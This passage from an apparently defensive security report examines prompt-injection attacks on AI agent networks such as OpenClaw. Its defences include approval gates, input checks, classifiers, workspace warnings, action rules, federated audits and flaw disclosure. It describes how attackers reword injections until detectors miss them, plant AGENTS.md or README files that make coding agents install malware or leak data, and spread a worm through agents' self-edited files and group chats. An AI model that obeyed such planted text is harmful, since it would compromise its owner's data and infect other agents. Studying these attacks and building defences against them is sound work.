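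Shi and colleagues reply that their system rarely needs the owner's approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of the proposed changes to the rules added permissions and therefore needed approval. At that rate, an agent that proposed 50 changes a day would need approval for about three of them. However, the benchmark's tasks are short and well defined, and an agent with less predictable work might need new permissions more often. Zha and Wang's defence would probably require approval much more often. If clients made ten requests a day and the software had no automatic check for them, the bookkeeper would have to give at least ten confirmations a day.

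Progent also worked well when nobody read the requests. The 1.0% attack success rate comes from the test in which it approved every change automatically, which Shi and colleagues used to model a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before it saw any hostile text. This result is less reassuring for tasks that start in a group chat, where the first request may itself be hostile.

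An owner can also avoid some permission requests by setting Progent to refuse all new permissions automatically. In the tests this was safer than approving them all, but the agent will fail at some tasks that turn out to need more permissions. The bookkeeper could use this setting for requests from the group and review new permissions only for their own tasks, which they are already paying attention to.

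Another option is to ask only about serious actions. Gentyala, who is promoting his own security framework, proposes a formula for choosing them:

risk = impact × (1 − confidence),

where impact is a fixed score for the damage an action could do and confidence is the agent's own estimate of how sure it is. The software asks a person if the risk exceeds a threshold. But this relies on the judgement that an attacker is trying to corrupt. If sending out all the clients' tax records has an impact of 100 and a manipulated agent is 99% confident, the risk is 1. A minor calendar change with an impact of 5 and a confidence of 50% scores 2.5, so the software could ask about the calendar and send the records without asking. It would be safer to base the decision on the impact alone.

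The approval request also has to show what the agent will actually do. A manipulated agent may describe its own action misleadingly, so the software should instead show the actual recipient and the full text of the message. The bookkeeper might not need to approve routine mail at all if the mail service held each message for ten minutes and let them cancel it.

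## Can ordinary language be validated as input?

Input validation works when someone can specify in advance what acceptable data looks like. Software can check a date, a file path or a web address against such a rule and get a definite answer. But a client's chat message can contain anything, and the available checks on its meaning only produce guesses.

### Where exact rules work

OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25157 is an example of a flaw that can arise when a program leaves out an exact check. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25157* (2026) locates the flaw in OpenClaw's Mac application, which can connect to another computer through SSH, a standard program for remote login. The application needs the other computer's name and the path of a project folder, and it mishandled both, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25157 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database.

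SSH treats text that begins with a dash as an option, and some options can make it run a command. The application didn't reject computer names that began with a dash, so a fake name could run a command on the user's own Mac. The application also copied the folder path into a script for the other computer. If the folder didn't open, the script printed an error message containing the path, and the other computer would run any command hidden in the path.

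Both mistakes have exact remedies. Software can refuse a name that starts with a dash, and it can mark a path as plain text so that no part of it counts as a command. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29. MITRE's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has OS Command Injection via Project Root Path in sshNodeCommand* (2026) rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 but classes the attack as local and complex, so it would have been poorly suited to recruiting machines in bulk. *OpenClaw Threat Intelligence Report* (Beardslee, 2026) traces the token leak, CVE-2026-25253, to a similar omission, in which the control panel trusted a gateway address in a link without validating it.

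Hermes Agent has a working check of this kind. It blocks access to any address on the machine itself or on a private network, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tried to move AgentWorm to Hermes. Without this rule, a hostile message could send the agent to the owner's router, or to an internal service that trusts every program on the machine. Internet standards reserve fixed ranges of addresses for private networks, so software can identify these addresses exactly.

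A check protects only the tools that use it, and Hermes's browser tool didn't use this one until about March 2026. *fix(security): add SSRF protection to browser_navigate* (2026), a change to Hermes's code, added it with two precautions. If the checking module fails to load, the browser tool opens nothing. The tool also checks the address again after the page loads, because a public address can redirect the browser to a private one.

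The rule still lets through a hostile page on a public address, because the danger is in the page's text.

### Why a message is different

Suppose the agent reads a request to send the March invoices to a new accountant. It should probably comply if the bookkeeper typed the request, but it should ignore the request if it was hidden in a stranger's PDF. The words are the same in both cases, so a rule that examines only the words must get one case wrong.

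An attacker can also phrase the same request in countless ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much rewording helps. They collected prompt injections from real websites and tested them on seven AI agents, with 1,024 tasks each. When an injection failed, other models used the agent's response to rewrite it, for up to 64 attempts per task.

The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. The rewritten ones succeeded on 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five agents. Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change something in an application, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often against the two strongest agents (8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5).

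A stranger who attacked the bookkeeper's agent would get less feedback than the researchers did. But the attacker could practise on a private copy of OpenClaw running the same model.

### Warnings in the agent's own files

The easiest defence is to write a warning in the workspace files. Zhang and colleagues tested three levels of warning, all based on advice that OpenClaw users share. The first calls for general caution, such as treating links as potentially hostile. The second adds that web pages, emails and other people's messages are data and never instructions. The third also forbids the agent to change its own workspace files because of a chat message, a web page or a skill's setup steps, which is what AgentWorm is designed to make it do.

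They ran 180 trials per level, spread across four models. The table shows how often the whole attack succeeded.

| Warning | Web route | Skill route | Direct route | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 81% | 59% | 65% |
| General caution | 45% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Outside text is data | 45% | 75% | 40% | 53% |
| Never change your own files on request | 25% | 50% | 35% | 37% |

The second level adds almost nothing to the first, since 55% and 53% differ by only three trials out of 180. The rise from 65% to 75% on the skill route is six trials out of 60 and could also be chance. The third level clearly helps, but the worm still succeeds in more than a third of trials even though the warning describes its method.

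The trial records suggest that a warning can fail once the worm's text is in the same workspace file because the model gives both equal authority. When they conflict, the model tends to follow the one with concrete, numbered steps, which is the worm's. This doesn't explain why the agent agreed to change the file in the first place. The paper gives only overall success rates for this test, so it isn't clear how often each warning prevented the first edit.

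Warnings may work better with other attacks and models, as the one-paragraph warning did in the study by Anthropic and EPFL.

Few owners seem to use the strongest kind of warning. Zhang and colleagues examined 393 persona files that OpenClaw users offer as templates, and 216 contained no security instructions. The paper reports in one place that fewer than five had the third level of protection, and in another that none did.

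A model may also recognise an attack and follow it anyway. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models the same web pages twice, once with a request to detect injections and once with an ordinary task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it had flagged the same page as an attack when asked to detect injections. This supports making detection a separate step, with software that blocks flagged text before the agent starts work.

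### Scanners that look for patterns

A pattern scanner searches text for signs of known attacks, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it. The scanner in Hermes blocked AgentWorm's three original payloads but missed all the rewritten versions.

For two of the three, Zhang and colleagues only had to change how they referred to files in the commands. The instruction to spread the worm was ordinary prose, so they did not have to disguise it.

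The scanner still stops attackers who copy an old payload without changing it. But Hermes's code is public, so a more careful attacker can run the scanner on a draft and revise it until the warnings disappear. Adding a rule for each new version would help only until the attacker revised it again, and a rule broad enough to catch every request to share setup steps would also block many legitimate skills.

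### Classifiers trained on attacks

A classifier, also called a detector, is a model trained to score text by how much it resembles an attack. The agent's software can run one on everything the agent is about to read and hold back any text that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also holds back more harmless text.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared fifteen classifiers on three benchmarks. Two contain the kind of text that an agent's tools return, and the third contains emails, tables and code. For each classifier and benchmark, Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless texts caused a false alarm, then counted how many attacks the classifier detected.

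| Classifier | Office, banking and travel tools (AgentDojo) | Customer-service tools (τ-bench) | Emails, tables and code (BIPIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

An owner who looked only at the last column would choose PIGuard, which was nearly useless on AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA, which probably explains the difference. The training data also included most of the attacks that Liu planted in the customer-service data, but only as short prompts. PIGuard detected those attacks no more often than ones it had not been trained on (52% against 56%), so detection seems to depend on whether the whole text looks like the training examples.

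PIGuard also raises disruptive false alarms. At its normal threshold, it flagged nearly 30% of the harmless AgentDojo results, including a notice that a password had been updated. Dropping every flagged text would have caused about 60% of the tasks to fail.

Large general models can do the same job. Chen and colleagues asked several to judge whole web pages. The detection rates below are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm figures in their paper. All are for pages in HTML, the format websites send.

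| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | About 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 80% | 4.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier that Chen and colleagues trained themselves, flagged up to 7.4% of harmless pages when it read them in other text formats. Its results may also overstate its accuracy, because the training and test pages came from the same collection, and Liu's findings suggest that it would do worse on unfamiliar text. The researchers built most of that collection from pages that an existing classifier or a list of suspicious phrases had already flagged, so attacks that both had missed never entered the test.

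Liu tested only fixed attacks and expects attackers who adapt to a particular classifier to lower all of the detection rates, so Liu calls these rates upper bounds.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a nuisance when attacks are rare. If p is the share of texts that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

dp / [dp + f(1 − p)].

Suppose that one text in 1,000 is hostile and the bookkeeper's classifier catches 82% of hostile texts (d = 0.82) and flags 1% of harmless ones (f = 0.01). In every 1,000 texts, it would flag about ten harmless ones and, on average, fewer than one attack, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real. A good classifier may do better on familiar text. Horizon-Labs, for example, flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results at its normal threshold.

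### Knowing who sent the message

The wording of a request can't alone establish whether it is legitimate, so the agent's software must also identify its source, which attackers try to fake. *SoK* (2026), a study of the many forms of prompt injection, includes data from a challenge in which people attacked a simulated email assistant with several defences, including classifiers. Attackers who could observe a defence relied far more on faking the apparent source of their text and on hiding the payload.

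Signing can protect skills from tampering, and it also prevents the simplest kind of forged message. The client's software signs each message with its private key, and the bookkeeper's software checks the signature with the matching public key. This check is exact and doesn't involve a model. However, the bookkeeper must first get the client's real public key, perhaps by asking for it in person, because a federated network has no administrator to vouch for the key.

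A signature would stop a stranger from posing as the client's agent, but not AgentWorm, because an infected agent would sign the worm's message with its own key, as it does every other message. The valid signature would give the bookkeeper even more reason to trust the text.

The software can also label each text with its source before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues suggest dividing the model's context into a protected zone for system text and an untrusted zone for chat messages, which a separate module would screen first. They didn't test this on OpenClaw, and they expect attackers might manipulate the labels. A label that the model only reads has the same weakness as a written warning. Labels are more useful when software enforces them, as CaMeL does by checking where a value came from before a tool runs.

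Even an honest source can give dangerous instructions. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a study of 6,214 websites of large companies and defence contractors. Many hosted guides for AI agents, and 120 of the guides pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that reported back when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The companies had written these guides themselves, so signatures on them would have been valid.

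### Files are input too

An agent can also pick up instructions from a file that nobody sent to it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports on an AGENTS.md file that the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer in October 2026. Codex looks for a file with this name in the folder where it is working and treats its contents as the project's rules. This one looked like dull engineering guidelines but included an instruction to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation.

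Operating systems ask the owner for approval before a program downloaded from the internet runs for the first time. A text file isn't a program, so it needs no approval. This exemption makes sense when a person opens the file, but an agent may carry out instructions in it.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever suspects a website, because browsers can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) describes a test page the company used to show that this was possible. The page saved the file when the visitor left.

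In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Codex follows instructions in such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes trusted once the owner has worked there. The file's 13 KB length also helped, because Codex refuses a short request to install a package. Claude Code required a different file, which redirected the agent's requests and the owner's login token to a server the researchers controlled. This worked about half the time.

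Both rates come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. But the situation seems common, since half of Forever's customers sometimes start an agent in their Downloads folder, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. Ordinary project files carry a similar risk. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data*, instructions hidden in setup guides made agents send private data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases.

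OpenClaw loads its standing instructions from its own workspace folder, so a file in Downloads wouldn't automatically become one of the bookkeeper's rules. The agent might still read it while looking for a client's PDF. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* repeats Forever's advice not to start any agent in Downloads and to look for instruction files the owner didn't write. Software can help find these files by name, even if it can't judge their contents.

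### Checking the action instead

The agent's software can also check each action the model proposes. A tool call has separate fields for details such as the recipient, the attachment and the file path, so exact rules can check them. Progent writes rules for each task that work at this stage. For the bookkeeper's agent, they might require that every recipient is on the client list, every attachment comes from the invoice folder and no request from the group changes a workspace file.

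The software has to check what an action will do. A shortcut in the invoice folder may lead to a file somewhere else, so the software should follow the shortcut before running the check, just as Hermes checks the address again after a redirect. Shell commands are harder, because a command is a small program and its effects may not be obvious from its text. Giving the agent a tool that only sends invoices would be safer than trying to recognise every dangerous command.

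Suppose the client's infected agent posts a message in the Telegram group asking the bookkeeper's agent to add some setup steps to its operating rules, email the March invoice to a new address and repeat the steps to the group. The message links to a public web page that contains the steps.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Format of the message | Passes, because the sender, text and channel are all in order |
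| Signature | Passes, because the client's agent signed it |
| Address of the linked page | Passes, because the address is public |
| Pattern scanner | Probably passes, if the attacker tested the wording |
| Classifier | May hold the message back |
| Written warning | May persuade the model to refuse |
| Rule about workspace files | Blocks the change to the operating rules |
| Rule about recipients | Blocks the invoice, because the new address isn't on the client list |
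| Rule about group replies | Lets the agent reply, because it does so every day |

The classifier and the warning might stop the message before the agent proposes anything. As a rough illustration, if the classifier misses 18% of attacks, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, and 37% of those succeed despite the strongest warning, about 7% of attacks get through (0.18 × 0.37). This assumes that the two defences fail independently. An attacker who could make ten independent attempts would then succeed at least once about half the time. The rules about files and recipients apply in the same way on every attempt, however the attacker words the message.

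The group reply is still a problem, because the software can't check its text against an exact rule. The bookkeeper could have the software write the replies instead, by putting a date or an invoice number into a fixed sentence. The agent could then confirm an appointment without being able to pass on the worm's setup steps, but it also couldn't answer a client's question about a late payment.

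## How can separate owners audit a shared network?

A company can send someone to inspect its agents and check whether they are secure, but nobody has the right to inspect every machine in a federated network. The bookkeeper can check their own node but has to rely on what the client says about the client's node.

In a "federated security audit", as the term is used here, owners check their own nodes by a common method and pool the results. The term has no settled definition. The approach described here is partly a proposal, because no well-known group of agent owners seems to do this yet.

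### Groups that already pool findings

Companies in the same industry have shared warnings for decades through information sharing and analysis centres. A bank that detects an attack can tell the financial sector's centre, which passes the technical details to other banks without naming the victim. Most members are organisations with their own security staff. They also mainly report what attackers did, whereas in an audit they would have to report their own weaknesses, which people are less eager to share.

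Some national computer emergency teams already issue public warnings about AI agents. ThaiCERT published *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* on 4 February 2026, three days after Koi disclosed ClawHavoc.

MISP, a free program for exchanging information about threats, is closer to what a federated network needs. Each organisation can run its own server and choose which entries to share and with whom. An entry might contain the fingerprint of a malicious file, a short value computed from the file's contents. Owners of agents could use MISP to share a list of malicious skills, but they couldn't use it to check whether another member's machine is clean.

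Public signature logs let people check that they all received the same software. Rekor, a log run by the open-source project Sigstore, records who signed a file and when. Outsiders can detect any attempt to change or delete an old entry. But a log, like a signature, doesn't show that the software is safe.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that is probably the nearest thing to pooled results for agents. It contains the verdicts of ClawHub's AI reviewer and three scanners, so it covers only the add-ons in one registry, not the machines that run them.

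### What outsiders can learn

Some owners publish their settings. On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for OpenClaw's main configuration file and found 104 files in 88 projects. After they removed duplicates and files that their software couldn't read, 82 remained.

| Kind of file | Files | Restricts commands | Turns on the sandbox | Requires gateway authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
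| Backups of owners' settings | 36 | 0 | 0 | 29 (81%) |
| Active deployments | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 (14%) |
| All usable files, including templates | 82 | 3 (3.7%) | 0 | 51 (62%) |

Most owners who had thought about security controlled who could connect. This keeps out strangers who scan for open gateways, but AgentWorm arrives through a chat the gateway already accepts.

The survey may not represent OpenClaw's users well. Almost half of the original 104 files were templates that may not be in use, and a careful owner might not put a settings file on GitHub. A settings file also doesn't show protection outside OpenClaw, such as a virtual machine around the whole agent. Even among backups like these 36, the share with the sandbox on could be as high as 9.7%, the upper end of the paper's 95% confidence interval. Still, sandboxing is rare among published configurations.

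A setting may also not do what its owner expects. Zhang and colleagues found 14 reports of problems with OpenClaw's approval system. In one, an owner who permanently approved a harmless command also unknowingly approved the shell, which can run any command. Another user reported that one value of the command-security setting had no effect in version 2026.3.31. An audit of the settings alone would miss both problems.

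Source code can reveal weaknesses that every copy of a program shares. Zha and Wang's analysis program maps how the parts of an agent framework call one another, then follows text from each file to the point where the software builds the model's context. In three frameworks, they found 11, 12 and 8 places where stored text could re-enter the context, and the agent could write to all of them during normal work.

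Everyone who runs the same version can use one such analysis, so the bookkeeper wouldn't have to repeat it. Owners would learn which files to watch, but not whether a worm has already written to those files. But they can't use Zha and Wang's list directly, because the paper leaves out the file names.

Outsiders can also examine the skills in a registry. *ClawdPwned* checked ClawHub's skills against a list of ten common risks in language model applications, published by the security non-profit OWASP, and rated only 1.9% as likely to be malicious. Other audits of the same registry have produced very different figures.

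### Why the counts disagree

Koi judged 12% of ClawHub's skills malicious. Later studies report higher shares, but they count different things. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that ClawHub's own security reports flagged 46.8% of its skills in March. *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counted every skill that had at least one risky version up to 18 March.

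| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (12%) |
| *ClawdPwned*, early 2026 | 2,556 | Likely malicious skills | 49 (1.9%) |
| Chen, Liao and colleagues, to 18 March | 21,420 | Skills that were ever risky | 9,837 (46%) |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | Suspicious skills | 25,504 (38%) |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | Malicious skills | 206 (0.3%) |

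The biggest difference is in the definitions. ClawHub calls a skill suspicious if someone should review it before trusting it, for instance because it asks for more access than it explains. Most such skills probably aren't attacks. The skills ClawHub calls malicious also vary. One of the 206 helps agents get past websites' checks for bots, which may harm the websites but not the person who installs it.

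Koi found seven times as many malicious skills as *ClawdPwned*, and differences in definition can't fully explain the gap. Removals may explain part of it. The two audits probably took place within weeks of each other, since they covered similar numbers of skills and the registry was growing fast. Without the 341 malicious skills Koi reported, its sample would have contained 2,516 skills, close to the 2,556 in *ClawdPwned*. ClawHub may therefore have removed many of the 341 before the *ClawdPwned* audit started. It can't have removed them all by then, because some of the 49 malicious skills in *ClawdPwned* use password-protected programs, as ClawHavoc did.

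The detection method could also have made a large difference. Nearly all the skills on Koi's list apparently came from one campaign, so an audit that checks for that campaign's trick will find hundreds of skills at once. *MalSkillBench* found that 607 of the 703 malicious skills it collected relied on a fake prerequisite in their installation instructions. A reviewer who took those instructions for ordinary documentation would miss most of the malicious skills.

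The abstract of *ClawdPwned* reports that 92.4% of the malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but 92.4% of the 49 malicious skills is 45.3, which is not a whole number. The abstract's percentages may refer to a larger group, such as individual findings.

Counting old versions makes surprisingly little difference. Chen, Liao and colleagues found that 9,435 skills were risky in their latest version, only 402 fewer than were risky in any version. Of the 18,682 skills whose history they could follow, just 35 started out harmless and became risky later. Half of those changed within about 57 minutes of their first release, so a check on the day of publication might still come too early.

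Even one scanner can give very different results over time. In March, VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills for which Holzbauer and colleagues had its results. At the end of May, it flagged 8% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' data. Neither paper explains the drop, but the registry grew about fourfold between the two studies, and VirusTotal may have changed its methods.

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested the scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. ClawHub's scanner based on a language model flagged 61% of the skills that the reviewers considered worth a closer look, VirusTotal 25% and a scanner for suspicious code patterns 22%. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates apply to a pool of only 276 skills that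 hadn't changed since March, and the reviewers flagged any serious concern, not just malice. But they show that an owner can't assume a skill is safe because no scanner flagged it.

Closer investigation usually reduces the number of suspicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started with 98,380 skills, selected 4,287 candidates and confirmed 157 as malicious by observing their behavior. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged skills with the software projects they came from, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That figure doesn't cover skills from ClawHub, which were excluded because they couldn't be linked to projects. An attacker could also make a malicious skill look harmless by building an innocent-looking project around it.

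Owners who want to combine their results therefore need to run the same test on the same version at about the same time. Otherwise, their figures will be as hard to compare as these.

### A minimal shared audit

Suppose the bookkeeper and 29 other owners have agents in the same channels and agree to run a small checking program once a month. Nobody has tested the design below as a whole, but each part uses a known technique.

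| Question | How the program tests it |
|---|---|
| Is the agent's software recent enough? | It compares the version with the oldest one the group considers safe |
| Can a stranger use the gateway? | Another member tries to connect from outside without logging in |
| Does the sandbox work? | A sandboxed tool tries to change a test file in the real workspace and to contact a forbidden site |
| Has a workspace file changed? | It compares each file with the copy the owner last approved |
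| Is a known malicious skill installed? | It compares the skills' fingerprints with the group's list |
| Can the agent read stored keys? | A sandboxed tool tries to open a fake key stored beside the real ones |

The answer to each question is pass, fail or unknown. If the program can't read a file, the answer is unknown, never a pass. Xiong and Zhang followed the same rule for 851 skills they couldn't properly evaluate.

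The program runs outside the agent because an infected agent might give false answers. It also doesn't use a language model, since a model that read an infected file might follow the instructions in it. Zha and Wang call this kind of check an opaque read, because a conventional program reads the file and returns only a limited result, such as whether the file has changed.

The file comparison is probably the most useful check against AgentWorm, whose text stays in the workspace file after restarts. It will show the worm's text if the owner saved a clean copy before the infection, but the owner still has to read the changes because an agent also edits these files for legitimate reasons.

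Each month's audit has four steps:

1. The owners run the program on an agreed day. The detailed results stay on their own machines.
2. The bookkeeper's software adds a long random number to the results, computes a fingerprint of both, signs it and posts it to the group's log. The other members can see that the bookkeeper has reported, but not the results. Without the random number, they could work them out, because six questions with three possible answers allow only 3⁶ = 729 different reports. Anyone could compute the fingerprints of all 729 and look for a match.
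3. Two members act as collectors and add up the failures for each question without seeing anyone's answer. Suppose the bookkeeper's sandbox failed, which counts as 1. The software picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 37, and sends it to one collector. It sends 64 to the other, because 37 + 64 = 101, which ends in 01. Each collector adds up the numbers they receive, and the last two digits of their combined total give the number of failures. They count the unknown answers in the same way.
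4. After the deadline, the group uses a public lottery result to choose three owners for a spot check and a witness for each. The witness receives that owner's detailed results and random number, confirms that they match the fingerprint in the log and repeats the tests. The witness also asks the collectors whether the numbers they received from that owner match the results.

The report has no free-text field, because people put secrets in text without noticing. Koc and colleagues had to remove 387 values that looked like secrets from their dataset before releasing it, even though the skills were already public. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials in published skills.

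Owners don't send the fingerprints of their workspace files either, because someone could identify a short file by guessing its contents. They download the list of malicious skills and check their own skills against it, so that nobody else learns which ones they use. The group should also avoid collecting details it doesn't need. ClawHub's website didn't show the email addresses of people who published skills, but Holzbauer and colleagues found that its programming interface returned them.

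### Owners who don't take part

Suppose that 18 of the 30 owners report and that 15 of them have a working sandbox. The group could announce that 83% of its sandboxes work, but it knows nothing about the other 12. If n is the number of owners, r the number who gave a definite answer and p the number who passed, the true share of working sandboxes lies between

p / n and (p + n − r) / n.

Here, the figure is between 50% and 90%. It may well be near the lower end, because owners who have turned on a sandbox are probably also more willing to run an audit.

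The group can make reporting a condition of staying in its private channels. This won't help in a public forum, where anyone's agent can post. Even in a private group, an owner who leaves may still share other channels with some of the members. If that owner's agent is infected and nobody checks it, it could keep reinfecting those members' agents.

### Compromised nodes that report themselves clean

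An attacker who controls the bookkeeper's machine can replace the checking program, report six passes and sign the report with the bookkeeper's key. The log would show only that the report came from that machine and hadn't changed since.

The spot checks are meant to catch this. If the group checks 3 of its 30 members each month, the chance that it has picked a particular node after t months is

1 − 0.9ᵗ,

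or 47% after six months and 72% after a year. If it checked ten members a month, the chance would be 91% after six months. That may be enough to discourage an owner from lying about their settings, but it is far too slow to stop a worm that can move to the next agent within minutes.

The witness also can't trust what a compromised machine displays. The owner would be safer starting the computer from a clean USB drive and examining the files from there. The witness can then send the agent a harmless message and look for setup steps in its reply, as Zhang and colleagues did to measure whether the worm spread. This could reveal an agent that spreads the worm but otherwise behaves normally, though it might miss a worm that spreads only at certain times.

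For these reasons, a clean report shouldn't increase trust in an agent. If the bookkeeper's agent accepted more instructions from agents that had passed, attackers would have a reason to fake the results.

A dishonest member could also sabotage the audit by sending the collectors numbers that add up to 50 instead of 0 or 1, which would make the total meaningless. The group might not find out who did it until a spot check. A member could also try to get a competitor's harmless skill listed as malicious, so at least two other members should confirm each entry before the group adds it.

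### Reports that help attackers

One of the 30 members may be an attacker. If the audit published each owner's results, that attacker could see whose sandbox was off and whose gateway was open. Publishing only a total, such as three failed sandboxes, would help the attacker much less, especially as the GitHub survey already suggests that most sandboxes are off.

Totals can still reveal which owners failed a check. If everyone who reports fails the same check, the total exposes them all. If one new owner joins and the number of failures rises by one, the others can guess whose node failed. The group could admit new members several at a time, publish totals only when at least ten owners have reported, and delay each total by a week so that owners can fix their nodes first.

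The two collectors could also combine their numbers and recover every answer. The group should therefore choose collectors who are unlikely to collude, and whose machines an attacker is unlikely to control at the same time. Using more collectors would make the answers harder to recover, because the software could split each answer into more parts, and anyone trying to recover it would need them all.

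A witness sees one owner's results in detail, so an attacker who has compromised the witness's machine could learn that owner's weaknesses. The owner can reduce this risk by fixing any failures before handing over the results. The witness can still check the original answers against the log, but an attacker would learn only about weaknesses that no longer exist.

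## How should flaws be disclosed when every owner must patch?

A shared audit can show the bookkeeper that their version of OpenClaw is too old, but first somebody has to find the flaw and the maintainers have to fix it. Each owner then has to hear about the fix and install it before attackers use the flaw. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes after a fix or on an agreed date.

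### One flaw from report to patch

CVE-2026-25253, the flaw that let a web page steal the gateway's token, went from discovery to public record in a week.

1. The finder reports the flaw privately. Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, describes how an automated tester from the security company Ethiack began probing an OpenClaw gateway at 13:21 UTC on 26 January. The tester confirmed the flaw at 15:05, and the company told OpenClaw's maintainers at 18:02.
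2. The maintainers check the report and agree on a remedy with the finder. At their request, Ethiack proposed a fix the next day.
3. The maintainers release the fix. It entered OpenClaw's main code on 28 January. Version 2026.1.29, the first release to contain it, came out on 30 January, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026).
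4. The flaw gets an identifier, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same one. MITRE, the non-profit that operates the CVE programme, reserved the number and published the CVE record within the same second on 1 February. Often someone reserves the number earlier, so that the first announcement can include it.
5. The maintainers publish an advisory that describes the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) gives 2 February as the date it appeared in GitHub's advisory database.
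6. Owners install the fix. depthfirst also advised them to replace their tokens if they suspected a leak, since updating the software doesn't necessarily cancel a stolen token.

The fix was released four days after the flaw was reported, which is fast, but for a day or two before the release, attackers could study the flaw while owners who used the official releases had nothing to install. Ethiack's post is dated 29 January, a day before the release, and links to complete exploit code, though the company edited the post later and may have added the link then. By 29 January the fix was also in OpenClaw's public code, where anyone could compare the new lines with the old ones and work out the flaw.

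Keeping the flaw secret for longer might not have worked. depthfirst had found it independently, also with an automated tool, and learned afterwards that somebody else had reported it. If two honest companies can find the same flaw at about the same time, a criminal might find it too.

Owners who rely on other institutions for news of flaws may hear late. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* gives 3 February as the date of public disclosure, five days after the date on Ethiack's post.

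### How many owners installed the fix

SecurityScorecard scanned the internet for OpenClaw control panels and published its results on 9 February, ten days after the release. According to Beardslee, it found that 78% of exposed instances were running outdated versions.

The scan inferred each panel's version from its web page title, which changed with the software's name. Rao's *42,900 OpenClaw Exposed Control Panels and Why You Should Care* reports that 39.5% of panels had the oldest name, Clawdbot, and 38.5% had the second, Moltbot. Only 22% had the current name, which was introduced at about the same time as the security fixes.

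An old title is good evidence of an old version, but SecurityScorecard's other figures are hard to reconcile with the 78%. *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* puts the vulnerable share at 35.4%, which matches Beardslee's figures of 15,200 instances vulnerable to remote code execution and 42,900 addresses. SiliconANGLE reports 63% from the same research. If 78% of the panels lacked the fix, at least 78% should have had the token leak, so the lower figures must come from narrower tests. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) separately counted more than 17,500 exposed and vulnerable instances on 3 February.

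Even 22% probably overstates the share of owners who updated. SecurityScorecard observed that the number of exposed instances kept growing after the fix, because new users were still arriving. Many of them would have installed the current version from the start. If half of the panels with the new name belonged to such users, only about 12% of older installations (11 of every 89) had been updated.

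On the other hand, people who expose a control panel to the internet may be less careful than most owners. The flaw also affected gateways that accept only local connections, and a scan can't count those.

Some new installations may also have had the flaw from the start. Rao notes that exposed panels cluster at a few hosting companies, with about 45% on Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that many people copy the same setup template. If a template installs an old version, someone has to update both the template and the machines already set up with it.

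### Flaws without a number

Many security tools use CVE numbers to match installed software with known flaws. In early 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers published advisories faster than anyone assigned CVE numbers to them. Socket, a company that checks open-source packages, counted more than 200 advisories on GitHub within three weeks of OpenClaw going viral, and only some had CVE numbers. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* analysed a smaller set, in which 39 advisories had a number and 74 didn't.

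The security company VulnCheck offered to handle 170 of the missing numbers at once. According to a summary on daily.dev, MITRE refused because it considered the bulk request a misuse of the process. VulnCheck later assigned at least some numbers. A GCVE (2026) record from early March shows that the company gave one to an OpenClaw flaw that already had a GitHub advisory.

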